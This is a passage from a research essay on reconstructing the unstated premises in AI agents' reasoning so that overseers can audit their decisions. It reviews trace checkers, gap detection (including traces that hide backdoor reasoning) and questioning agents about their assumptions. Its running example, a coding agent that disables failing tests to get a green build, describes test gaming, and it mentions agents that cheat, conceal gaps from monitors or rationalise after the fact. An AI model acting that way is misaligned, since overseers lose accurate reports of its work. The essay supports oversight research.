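### Overlap, disagreement and short lists

Pyon and Ri (2022) note in *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that philosophers have criticised argumentation schemes several times. Other researchers have continued to apply them in law and many other fields. One problem is that schemes overlap. The list Favero and colleagues used has separate entries for arguments from consequences, positive consequences and negative consequences. The agent's decision also fits the scheme for positive consequences, since skipping the tests would supposedly produce a green build.

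This is a serious problem for anyone who wants each argument to have one correct label, but much less so for an overseer. One question for the positive consequences scheme is whether the good result is likely to happen. That question leads directly to P1, which the five questions for practical reasoning can miss. An overseer can ask the questions for both schemes and drop the duplicates. This makes the list longer, and the competition results suggest that models are weakest at choosing from a long list.

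Models and human annotators also disagree about which scheme an argument fits. In *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the arguments in 402 student essays with schemes and premise types from Carneades, and a second copy reviewed the labels. The reviewer accepted only 34.6% of the essays at the first attempt, and unsuitable schemes made up 38.9% of the problems it raised. It accepted 91.3% after up to five rounds, but there were no correct labels to compare against, so this shows only that the two copies had come to agree. In Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), both human annotators gave up on 9 of 60 arguments because they couldn't see how the text fitted the scheme that earlier annotators had assigned.

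While classification is unreliable, schemes are safer to use for generating critical questions than for filling in missing premises. Software that mislabels an argument and then fills in the scheme's template will attribute a premise from the wrong kind of argument to the agent. If the software only generates critical questions, a wrong label will make some of them irrelevant, though one may still be useful by chance. Adding questions written without a scheme offers some protection against a wrong label.

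A fixed list will also miss premises specific to the case. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri matched the models' valid questions to the arguments they challenged, only 52 of the 207 matches involved a question on the theory's lists. About 16% of the 207 involved a request for a definition, a type of question the lists didn't contain. For the agent, such a question might be "What counts as a green build?", which is probably the quickest way to recover P1.

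Walton and Godden accept that the lists of critical questions are incomplete. They hold that a defeasible argument is always open to further questions, and that there may be other reasons to reject its conclusion even if every question on the list is answered satisfactorily. On this view, the list is a minimum, and the critic should add whatever questions the case requires.

The question about side effects doesn't tell the overseer which harms to look for, even if it covers every possible harm. For example, the agent may be assuming that somebody will remember to turn the two tests back on after the release. An engineer who has seen a skipped test stay skipped for years would ask about this immediately, but a monitor working from the list might accept that skipping two tests for one release does no harm.

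## What happens when missing steps are filled in on a chain of thought?

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems that fill gaps in a model's own trace rather than in tweets or essays. Most of them wanted more reliable answers in mathematics, law and medicine. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the added premise is the one the model used, provided that it is true and the step follows from it. An overseer who wants to know why an agent skipped two tests needs the premise the agent actually used, so these results apply only partly to oversight.

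### Checking a trace one step at a time

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, combine a language model with a logic solver. (This is Yu Feng, not Hunter's co-author.) Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a growing list of accepted statements and puts each step of the trace through the same routine:

1. **Translation.** A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the step into first-order logic, which can express arithmetic and phrases such as "every child". If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step *untranslatable*.
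2. **Contradiction.** A solver called Z3 checks whether the accepted statements rule the step out. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. **Entailment.** The solver checks whether the accepted statements entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. **Premises.** If the step is neither ruled out nor entailed, the language model proposes premises from the question, the documents or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that conflict with the list, joins the rest together and runs the solver again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.
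5. **Judging.** As an optional extra, a language model judges whether the source supports each premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable in context.

The running example is about whether a child called Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the document's rule, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step in the trace | Premise VeriCoT supplies | Source |
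|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The third step gets the rule slightly wrong, but the error is harmless. Anyone 18 or younger is also under 21, so the trace's version follows from the real rule.

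Feng, Weir and colleagues say that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie at 15 at most. It wouldn't with this premise, because "at most 18" allows Charlie to be 14, so the solver would find the step ungrounded. A contradiction would also require a lower limit on Charlie's age. The trace fails either way, but an overseer should care about the difference, because a contradicted step conflicts with something already accepted, while an ungrounded one may only be unexplained.

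The first step shows why the judge is useful. VeriCoT lets a premise repeat the step it supports, which Ben-Naim and colleagues' minimality condition would forbid. According to one passage in the paper, the context states only that Charlie "lives with Bob". If so, nothing would support the premise that Bob is his parent, though the benefit depends on it. The solver would still accept the premise, and only the judge could catch the problem.

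### What passes and what fails

Feng, Weir and colleagues tested VeriCoT on artificial puzzles made of facts and rules (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA). A trace passes if every step follows from the accepted statements. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that pass without supplied premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
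| Traces that pass with them | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers, all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, passing traces | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, failing traces | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Almost no trace passes as written, so most passes depend on the supplied premises. On ProofWriter, a pass is a good sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ, it means very little, because failing traces had right answers nearly as often, and with only about 86 passing traces the difference could easily be chance. An overseer who investigated every failure would have to read three-quarters of the medical traces and 85% of the tax ones.

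The language model used as a judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the source as supported by it. It rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises as acceptable but only 77% to 81% as necessary, probably in large part because VeriCoT has no step that removes superfluous premises. These ratings may not match human judgment, since the models in Allein and colleagues' study disagreed with human judges on half of the causal chains.

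Most of the remaining failures are ungrounded steps. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the trace correctly used the fact that the mouse eats the tiger, then added that nothing else eats anything. VeriCoT marked this claim as ungrounded. The claim is false, because the rabbit eats the dog in the same puzzle, but VeriCoT had apparently not put that fact on its list. The trace's answer was right and didn't depend on the claim.

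In a more useful case, from BioASQ, a supplied premise exposed a contradiction. The trace included the claim that certain pores in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules, but an earlier step said the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons. VeriCoT supplied the premise that drug molecules of this kind weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the conflict. A reader who didn't know the weights could easily have missed it.

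The untranslatable example is more worrying for oversight, because the model removed a doubt that an overseer would usually want to keep. A trace about employment tax said there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's logic has no way to express "might". When the researchers showed the model the error, it deleted the sentence as unnecessary, and the new trace passed.

This kind of feedback raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the proportion of correct answers barely changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two. The models seem to have got better at writing traces that pass, but only slightly better, if at all, at answering the questions. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses checkable traces in reinforcement learning, so it would need the same comparison of pass rates and accuracy.

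Several 2026 systems also check traces step by step. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates the trace into a formal language that a computer can compile. *SymStep* (2026) checks each claim while the model is still reasoning, because an early error has already spread by the time the trace is finished. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) point out that existing tests of faithfulness often only change the written chain and see whether the answer changes, without checking whether the steps have any support. Their system, *NSF-CoT*, addresses this gap.

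A language model used instead of a solver to check whether each step follows can miss an unstated premise, because it may fill in the premise without detecting the gap. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that, on legal texts, models often marked a conclusion as following when the text left it open, which the paper attributes to implicit assumptions. Giving the models logical formulas instead of prose reduced the problem, but their answers still differed from the solver's.

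These methods work better in mathematics. *ProofGap* (2026) turns each gap in a written proof into a small formal task that lists the assumptions available at that point and the goal to prove. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent filled in the details of the open steps in difficult proofs and accepted a proof only when it had verified all of them. It rejected every invalid proof in the test and failed to verify only three valid ones.

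### Restoring steps that somebody deleted

VeriCoT supplies premises so that a solver can check a step. *Mind the Gap: Bridging Thought Leap for Improved Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2025) describes CoT-Bridge, a language model that writes the missing steps of mathematical solutions without using a solver. (Stahl and colleagues' study of essays is a different paper with the same main title.) CoT-Bridge was built to improve training data, because experts leave out steps that seem trivial to them and models then learn less from the solutions.

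The researchers started with complete solutions of at least six steps and deleted up to three steps from each, always keeping the last. They left a fifth of the solutions intact so that the model, CoT-Bridge, would also learn when to add nothing. After training on 588,000 examples, it had to find and fill gaps in new solutions. Of the places it flagged, 78.02% were places where the researchers had deleted steps, and it found 78.37% of all such places. A general model ten times its size, with no special training, scored about 34% on both measures.

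Adding steps in the right place mattered a great deal. The researchers trained small models on the original solutions, on solutions that CoT-Bridge had completed, and on solutions with extra steps inserted at random places. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two of these comparisons.

| Model and training set | Original | Steps at random places | Steps where CoT-Bridge found gaps |
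|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87% | 53.51% | 56.26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09% | 33.06% | 34.44% |

However, better training results don't show that each inserted step is correct. When the researchers removed the NuminaMath steps that a separate scoring model had rated worst, accuracy fell from 56.26% to 55.04%. Either the scoring model was wrong about those steps or flawed steps can still help a model learn, and the researchers think both may be true.

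The larger problem is that CoT-Bridge's 78% measures how well it finds steps that the researchers had deleted. As with Stahl and colleagues' essays, the program's version of a deleted step can be compared with the original, but a premise that the model never wrote has no original. A missing line of algebra also normally follows from the lines before it, so a competent reader can work it out. Neither P2 (the tests are faulty) nor P3 (the user cares more about the green light than about correct dates) follows from anything the coding agent wrote, and skill at restoring algebra won't help anyone choose between them.

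A program that repairs a finished trace has access to the argument's conclusion, as Feng and Hunter's premise generator does. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) points out that a model writing a trace can't use text it hasn't produced yet. The program may therefore insert a step that makes sense only given a conclusion the model had not yet reached.

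Fillings can be graded without an original by accepting any that works. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removed steps from formal proofs, typically eleven or twelve steps long, and gave full credit for any sequence that validly filled the gap. Some gaps couldn't be filled, and the right answer was to add nothing. This is a fair test of mathematical ability, and the unfillable gaps would be a useful control for premise generators, which rarely have the option of adding nothing. But the grading treats all valid fillings as equally good, so P2 and P3 would both get full marks once the other premises were in place.

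Another way is to study a reasoner whose unwritten steps researchers can inspect. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) rewrites the internal reasoning of Z3, the solver that VeriCoT uses, as readable steps, which gives researchers a reference for any step they remove. The ten language models tested could often restore a missing step when plenty of the surrounding proof remained, but did much worse when even a modest amount of it was removed. They had particular trouble with intermediate steps that connect parts of a proof. Researchers cannot yet read a language model's activations as completely as they can read Z3's reasoning.

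A model may also have computed a step that is missing from its text. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models traces with steps missing and found that accuracy fell by only about 2% on average. A small model, Ministral 3B, lost 15% and sometimes guessed, while larger models could fill in the missing steps themselves. The steps CoT-Bridge adds may be those a small model needs to follow the argument, rather than those a large model left out.

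### Looking for gaps by surprise

Supplying a premise at every step takes a lot of work, so it would help to know where premises are missing. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tried to locate omitted reasoning by measuring how well a smaller model, QwQ-32B, could predict what came next. A step should be harder to predict if the reasoning that led to it is missing.

Their cheaper method uses perplexity. If the small model gives the tokens of a trace (words or pieces of words) the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, then

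perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the other method, which works with sentences, the small model writes the next step and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether it captures the main idea of the real one.

Ivanova and colleagues used traces from programming problems, including some where the model had been instructed to hide a backdoor in its code. They deleted random passages from some traces and the passages discussing the backdoor from others. The sentence method separated the honest traces from those with random deletions almost perfectly. It also distinguished honest traces well from those missing their backdoor passages, with an area under the curve of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perplexity was little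 better than chance in this second comparison, which is the most relevant to oversight.

Asking a small model whether the trace skipped any steps worked badly. It flagged 13% of the intact honest traces and only 31% of those with a fifth of the text removed. It also flagged 52% of the intact traces that openly discussed the backdoor, so it may have been reacting to strange content more than to missing steps.

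Ivanova and colleagues say their deletions may be a "crude approximation" of hidden reasoning and advise against adopting the methods yet. A commenter on their post added that a model that deliberately leaves something out could probably also disguise the gap. Random deletions leave abrupt transitions, and the sentence method may be detecting those.

Two later papers give more reasons for caution about predictability. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models predict each other's mathematical steps much more easily than human ones, even after the researchers rewrote the human solutions in another style. A step may therefore be surprising because of who wrote it rather than because something is missing. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also used a small model's surprise, to track where a larger model's trace introduced new clues. The curve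 for a single trace looked random, and patterns appeared only when many curves were averaged. An overseer might use such averages to notice that an agent's traces had more gaps after its last update, but not to find the missing premise in one decision.

Prompted scores avoid some of this noise. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) has a language model rate the "jumpiness" of each step, or how much connecting material a small model would lack. A companion prompt has the model rate the damage done by deleting a step, and instructs it not to fill in missing logic with its own reasoning. The instruction is sensible, but a model that fills gaps without noticing may be unable to follow it.

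The agent's decision to skip the tests might not register as surprising. Programmers skip failing tests before deadlines often enough that a small model could easily predict the agent's third sentence. The premise behind a familiar shortcut may be the hardest to find by measuring surprise, because the shortcut doesn't seem to be missing a step.

### Listing the assumptions first

In *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025), the model writes down its assumptions before it solves the problem. The first prompt instructs the model to list the facts and assumptions a solution requires. The second instructs it to label each one "supported" or "missing", based only on the question. The third instructs it to answer using only the supported ones, and to give a conditional answer if something essential is missing.

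They prove that with a perfect audit, no unsupported assumption can affect the answer. This is true almost by definition, because their idealised solver depends only on the question and the approved assumptions. A real language model isn't restricted this way, and it still reads the rejected assumptions because the third prompt includes them with their labels.

Their result for imperfect audits is more informative. It limits how much the expected error can rise above that of a perfect audit:

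extra error ≤ Σ βᵢuᵢqᵢ + Σ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

The first sum covers unsupported assumptions that the audit approves. For assumption i, uᵢ is the chance that it is unsupported, βᵢ is the chance that the audit approves it anyway, and qᵢ is the chance that the solver then uses it. The second sum covers supported assumptions that the audit rejects. Here αᵢ is the chance of that mistake, pᵢ is the chance that the solver would have needed the assumption, and Δᵢ is the largest loss that removing it could cause.

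If there are ten assumptions, each with β = 0.1, u = 0.2, q = 0.5, α = 0.05, p = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5, the sums are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error rate could be up to 30 percentage points higher than with a perfect audit. This limit may be loose, but it grows with the number of assumptions, and an agent's decision can depend on far more than ten.

Three small models generally did as well or better on school mathematics problems with the method than with the alternatives. Mistral 7B, for example, solved 48%, 64% and 74% of the problems in three collections, four to eight percentage points more than with an ordinary chain of thought. Abdaljalil and colleagues report accuracy but not how often a rejected assumption influenced an answer, so the experiments don't test the method's guarantee.

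An acknowledged limitation of the method is that it relies on the model's ability to audit itself. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests that this is a serious weakness in software work. Coding agents given a series of twenty related requests built on their own unnoticed mistakes, and when asked to review work, they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message that something was wrong restored part of the lost performance.

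*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) assigns the audit to a separate verifier. The model has to cite a passage for each claim, and the verifier estimates how likely the claim is to be true, first with that passage blacked out and then with it restored. If the model claimed 95% confidence but restoring the passage raised the verifier's estimate only from 50% to 70%, the citation doesn't justify the confidence. This method catches citations that add little support, but it works only when there is a passage to black out.

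Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, work backwards from the goal to the conditions for reaching it, then check which ones the question provides. On a set of mathematics problems, some with information removed, this raised the share of incomplete problems that GPT-5 recognised from 61.54% to 76.92%. One of their examples asks how many apples John bought if he gave three to Mary and has five left. Liu and colleagues conclude that nothing is missing, but the expected answer, eight, assumes that John didn't eat any. A checklist can miss a premise like this because everyone takes it for granted and a school exercise wouldn't mention it.

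*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) is the closest successor for software. Wu counts a proposition as an implicit assumption if the user's request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. For example, a model asked for a login system may write code that stores passwords with MD5, a weak method, when the request would have allowed a stronger one. The developer can reject that assumption, and Wu's system then rewrites only the affected code.

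Wu's benchmark has 180 tasks with 676 such assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score of 0.816, but only 0.66 when the description also had to match the reference's design decision. Only 3% of the tasks involved a security assumption, so a high average could hide failures on security assumptions, which matter most.

This definition is useful to an overseer because anyone can run the code and see how it behaves. It would cover the agent's assumption that it may skip tests without asking first, since it could have asked. It doesn't help with P2 and P3, because the agent would act the same way under either one.

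### When no document settles the premise

VeriCoT would handle P1, the claim that a skipped test counts as a pass, very well, because the release rules are written down. The language model could find the relevant line, and the judge could compare it with P1. Checking P2 needs an experiment, which an engineer can run.

P3 would probably never reach the overseer, because no document supports it and a judge would presumably not accept it as common sense. The filter that makes VeriCoT's premises reliable would therefore bias the reconstruction toward charitable premises, as a store of sound engineering practice would. An unsupported assumption is an error to remove before solving a mathematics problem, but it may be what an overseer needs to find. An overseer who uses these systems should therefore keep the premises they reject, along with the steps that would have needed them.

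Methods that locate gaps have a similar limitation. *EntroCoT* (2026) splits a trace at the points where the model was uncertain and tests each segment by having a model finish the problem eight times from there. If the finished answers are often wrong, the segment is suspect. The test requires an exact right answer, so the researchers say it can't be used for legal argument or any task whose correct conclusion is subjective. A decision about whether to release software with two tests turned off also has no answer key.

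When the missing premise is about what an agent is permitted to do, someone can write a document that states it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the automatic checkers that approve or block actions in three widely used coding agents. Given only the user's original request, the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond it. In one case, a checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files. According to the title, stating the scope of the permission helped. If the release instructions said that agents may not disable tests, the overseer could block the skip without recovering any premise.

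Nobody can write down every requirement in advance. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 tasks in which the user leaves some requirement unsaid, such as protecting privacy or avoiding an irreversible mistake. The agent could discover each requirement by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks. If agents miss such requirements while acting, a similar model asked to list them for a monitor may miss them too.

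Goals are even harder to recover, because the evidence about them comes largely from the agent. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email either because the user approved it or because the agent guessed the user would want it. The log shows the same action in both cases. The paper proposes letting an agent that runs experiments save a change only after linking it to a hypothesis formed beforehand.

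*EPISTEME* (2026) applies a similar rule to every command. The software that runs the agent won't run a command until the model declares what kind of action it is, then compares the declaration with what happened. On tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, the declarations exposed cheating. The comparison would flag an agent that declared a repair and then turned off two tests, but not one that declared it was skipping them, whether it thought the tests were faulty or thought the user wouldn't care.

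The user could also add a note saying that correct dates matter more than the deadline. That would make P3 false, and VeriCoT could then report a contradiction if the agent wrote P3 down. But the agent could still rely on P3 without writing it down, and a system that fills the gap from the documents will supply a more acceptable premise instead.

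## Can the model be asked what it assumed?

When nobody can question the arguer, Hitchcock advises asking whether any available warrant would justify the step. But an overseer can usually question a coding agent, either in the same session or by showing the model its earlier text. The agent that skipped two date-handling tests could say whether it thought the tests were faulty (P2) or thought the user cared more about the green light than about correct dates (P3). It will almost certainly answer, but it may construct its answer from the same three sentences the overseer has already read.

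### Proposing a premise and asking about it

Edward Chang and Emily Chang made such questions part of *TRACE*, their July 2026 design for recording and auditing an agent's reasoning. They use Toulmin's division of an argument into six parts. Besides the claim, the grounds (the stated reasons) and the warrant, there is the backing, which supports the warrant, the qualifier, which indicates how strongly the claim holds, and the rebuttal, which gives the conditions under which it would fail. An evaluator, which may be a language model, works through them in order:

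1. It extracts the claim. If there isn't one, the text is not an argument.
2. It extracts the grounds. If there are none, it asks the source what supports the claim.
3. It tests whether the grounds support the claim by default, with nothing added. If they don't, it writes the smallest premise W that would bridge the gap and asks, "your argument assumes W; is that your assumption?"
4. It asks what supports the warrant, and takes the answer apart in the same way.
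5. It compares the strength of the claim with the strength that the grounds allow.
6. It goes through the critical questions for the argument's scheme and treats unanswered questions about exceptions as possible rebuttals.

Each part then gets one of five labels. A part is *stated* if the text contains it, *elicited* if the source supplied or confirmed it when asked, and *reconstructed* if the evaluator supplied it. It is *absent* if neither could supply it, and *contradicted* if the source's statements about it conflict. If the evaluator finds no plausible bridge, it rejects the step as a non sequitur.

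The labels are useful because they stop a reader from mistaking the evaluator's premise for the agent's. The instruction to write the smallest bridge is less helpful. Taken literally, it produces P0, the bare conditional, which an agent that has just drawn the conclusion can hardly deny. Chang and Chang don't follow it strictly in their own example, an argument that schools should fund music programmes because music students score higher in mathematics. They supply the warrant that music training causes the improvement and that schools should fund whatever causes improvement. This premise is much stronger than the argument needs, but a critic can dispute either half of it.

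Step 3 also asks a leading question. If the evaluator offers P2, an agent that relied on P3 can simply agree. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that reframing a situation changed how models described their own state, even though the state stayed the same. That experiment concerned statements such as "I'm uncertain", not missing premises, but the same weakness would make a "yes" to P2 hard to interpret. An overseer could reduce the problem by asking an open question first, then offering several candidates in random order, including P3 and "none of these".

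### How much the evaluator had to supply

*TRACE* summarises the result in a number called the charity delta:

Δ = weight of the essential parts the evaluator reconstructed ÷ weight of all the essential parts

A part's weight reflects how much of the argument's support depends on it. Chang and Chang don't give numerical weights, so the ones in this table are only illustrative. P1 is the premise that a skipped test counts as a pass.

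| Essential part | Weight | Nobody asks the agent | It confirms P1 | It confirms P1 and P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: skip the two tests | 0.1 | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Grounds: the deadline and the two failures | 0.3 | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| P1 | 0.3 | Reconstructed | Elicited | Elicited |
| P2 | 0.3 | Reconstructed | Reconstructed | Elicited |
| **Charity delta** | | **0.6** | **0.3** | **0** |

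Before anyone questions the agent, the evaluator has supplied 60% of the argument by weight. Two one-word answers from the agent reduce that share to zero. The score would be the same if the agent had explained which dates the tests get wrong, or if it had relied on P3 and agreed to P2 because P2 sounded better. The charity delta therefore measures how much of the argument the source has endorsed, which may differ from how much it used.

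The procedure has no separate result for a denial. A plausible premise that the source doesn't confirm counts as reconstructed, so the delta stays at 0.3 whether the agent denies P2 or ignores the question. The record should keep a denial because it would probably be the most informative answer the overseer could get: it rules out the innocent explanation or at least requires the agent to offer another.

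*TRACE* proposes a design but reports no test of it. Chang and Chang plan a benchmark and specify in advance some results that would count against the design, such as a single model call filling in the whole record as well as the staged procedure does, at a similar cost. They also recommend that people audit a sample of the reconstructed warrants, because a language model may be unreliable at judging what an argument assumes. Such an audit could show that P2 is a reasonable reading of the three sentences, but not that the agent had it in mind.

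### Questions that name the problem, and questions that don't

In an earlier method, *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024), a model drafted a plan for solving a problem and then answered eight questions about it, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical connections are valid. The model could write its solution only if at least seven answers were positive. Otherwise it drafted a new plan. After five attempts, five positive answers were enough, and after ten the model used its latest plan regardless of the answers.

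On 40 reasoning and mathematics questions, the method raised the scores of five 2024 models by about 5% on average. GPT-4o, one of the five, did the scoring. Part of the gain came from planning alone. On the reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.05 out of 10 normally, 8.3 with a plan, and 8.4 with a plan and the critical questions.

Castagna and colleagues aimed to improve the model's answers, and their questions are too general to recover a particular premise. For example, a model can answer "Is the conclusion logically derived from the premises?" without stating the premises. An agent relying on P3 could probably answer yes to all eight questions, because skipping the tests is a sensible plan if the user doesn't mind wrong dates.

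More specific questions can bring out things that a model would not otherwise mention. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pictures with instructions that contained a hidden flaw. One instruction was to turn off the computer and store it, but the picture showed several computers on the desk. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw unprompted in 31.49% of cases. When the researchers asked about the flaw directly, for example whether several things in the picture fitted the instruction, o3 was right 83.48% of the time.

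The two figures are not directly comparable. The direct question named the type of flaw and needed only a yes or no, whereas in the unprompted test another model judged a free-form answer. Every item was flawed, so the right answer to the direct question was the same throughout each category. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored 96.47% on missing objects, where the answer was always "no", and 3.30% on contradictions, where it was always "yes". It was presumably saying "no" to nearly everything. Repeating one answer can't explain o3's result, because o3 scored between 75% and 98% in all four categories. But the test included no flawless instructions, so it doesn't show how often o3 would report a flaw that wasn't there.

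A direct question also requires the overseer to have thought of the problem. Yan and colleagues avoided this by requiring the model to ask the user a clarifying question before doing anything else. o3's questions then addressed the hidden flaw in 94.62% of cases. When o3 could choose between asking and answering, it asked only 13.76% of the time.

Requiring the agent to ask the user one question first might work well for the skipped tests. The agent might ask whether correct dates could wait until after the release, and the user's reply would show whether P3 is true, whatever the agent had been assuming. However, the user would have to answer an extra question on every task, including the many that have no hidden problem.

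Models also failed to report some flaws that they had identified. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before its answer, it identified the flaw in 40.9% of the reasoning texts but in only 17.7% of the answers. These are old models, and newer ones may report more of the flaws they identify, but an overseer who questions an agent should compare its answers with its reasoning trace when one is available.

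### Defending the reasoning and defending the explanation

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert made a comparison of this kind in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, published in September 2026. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas on which people could reasonably disagree. For each dilemma they collected the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model then gave the reader. They examined the two texts separately:

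1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in the text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
2. The model that had written the text answered the questions.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored the answers on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave enough support. Both judges also scored the defence as a whole.

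Two judges scored each of the 3,389 defences, which produced 6,778 sets of scores. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion in 89.6% of cases, and people reviewed the other 352. Much of this agreement could be expected by chance, because only 18.2% of the sets of scores recorded a failure. Two judges who each failed that proportion at random would agree about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures, and the judges agreed on only about 70% of those two models' defences. Some of the disagreement about Llama came from a formatting problem that mixed up its reasoning and its answer.

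The reasoning and the justification used the same scheme in 58% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The most common scheme in both was value-based practical reasoning, in which someone chooses an action because it serves a value. It accounted for about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications. If the labels were assigned independently at those rates, they would match about half the time, so the observed agreement is above chance but well short of complete. Some mismatches may be labelling errors, because one model assigned all the labels and human annotators often disagree about schemes too.

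However, the change was systematic. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models switch to whichever argument is easiest to defend to a reader in a short text. A coding agent might do the same, weighing the user's priorities in its trace and then explaining the decision by pointing to the green build. An overseer who read only the explanation would look for P1 and have no reason to consider P3.

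Models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications, even though the justifications were more polished. The differences were small, at 0.035 for believability and 0.027 for sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they were in the same direction for all eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score. They couldn't score GPT-5.4's reasoning because it was encrypted.

A simpler explanation than better reasoning is that models had more text to draw on when they defended their reasoning. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation before asking about it. This left both texts visible, whereas models defending their justification could see only the justification. The researchers could have tested this explanation by pasting the justification back in the same way, but they didn't. For most models, the reasoning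 was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude did better with its reasoning text even though it was shorter than its justification. But Claude's and Gemini's reasoning texts were summaries written by the providers' software, so the comparison for those two models doesn't involve the original reasoning.

Even without these problems, the scores would measure how well a model can defend a text, not whether the text's premises produced the verdict. A useful test would be to ask each model to defend another model's reasoning. If it did this as well as it defended its own, a good defence would give an overseer very little evidence about where the reasoning came from.

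### Answers invented after the fact

People often give sincere but false accounts of their own choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which participants explained why they preferred one item to another. Their reasons were plausible, but further investigation showed that they had not produced the choice.

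Language models have at least as much opportunity to do this. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model's explanation comes from a separate computation that starts from the answer it has already given. The information that led to the answer may still exist in the model, but the second computation may not use it. The model could instead work out what would make the answer reasonable, as any outsider could. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may also give the explanation its listener seems to want. In the coding agent's case, an overseer would hope to hear that the tests looked faulty.

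A convincing confession is not much better evidence of what a model assumed. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing, learned the right answer and explained their mistakes. They almost never blamed the text or the set-up. The most self-critical model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, admitting for example that it had taken enthusiasm for sports as a sign of youth. The bias also affected that model's judgements the most. The study didn't test whether the diagnosis was useful by checking if a model did better on a new example after its confession. The models also explained themselves after learning that they were wrong, so they could work backwards from that.

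*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It had models edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models more often produced edits that changed the decision, so they had some grasp of what it depended on. Guiding the models with a rationale made the edits look more like human ones but less often effective. An overseer could similarly ask the coding agent what would have to be different for it to leave the tests on. The answer, perhaps "if the tests were right about leap years", describes a situation that may actually arise.

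### What an answer commits the agent to

Argumentation theorists can reply that it doesn't much matter where an answer came from. In Walton's theory, people who make a claim in a dialogue take on a commitment, and others may hold them to it. If the agent says it skipped the tests because they were faulty, it is committed to running sound tests. If it later skips a sound test, its conduct contradicts its answer, and the overseer can see this without knowledge of the agent's internals.

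This reply is only useful if a model's answers tell us something about its later conduct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

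gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

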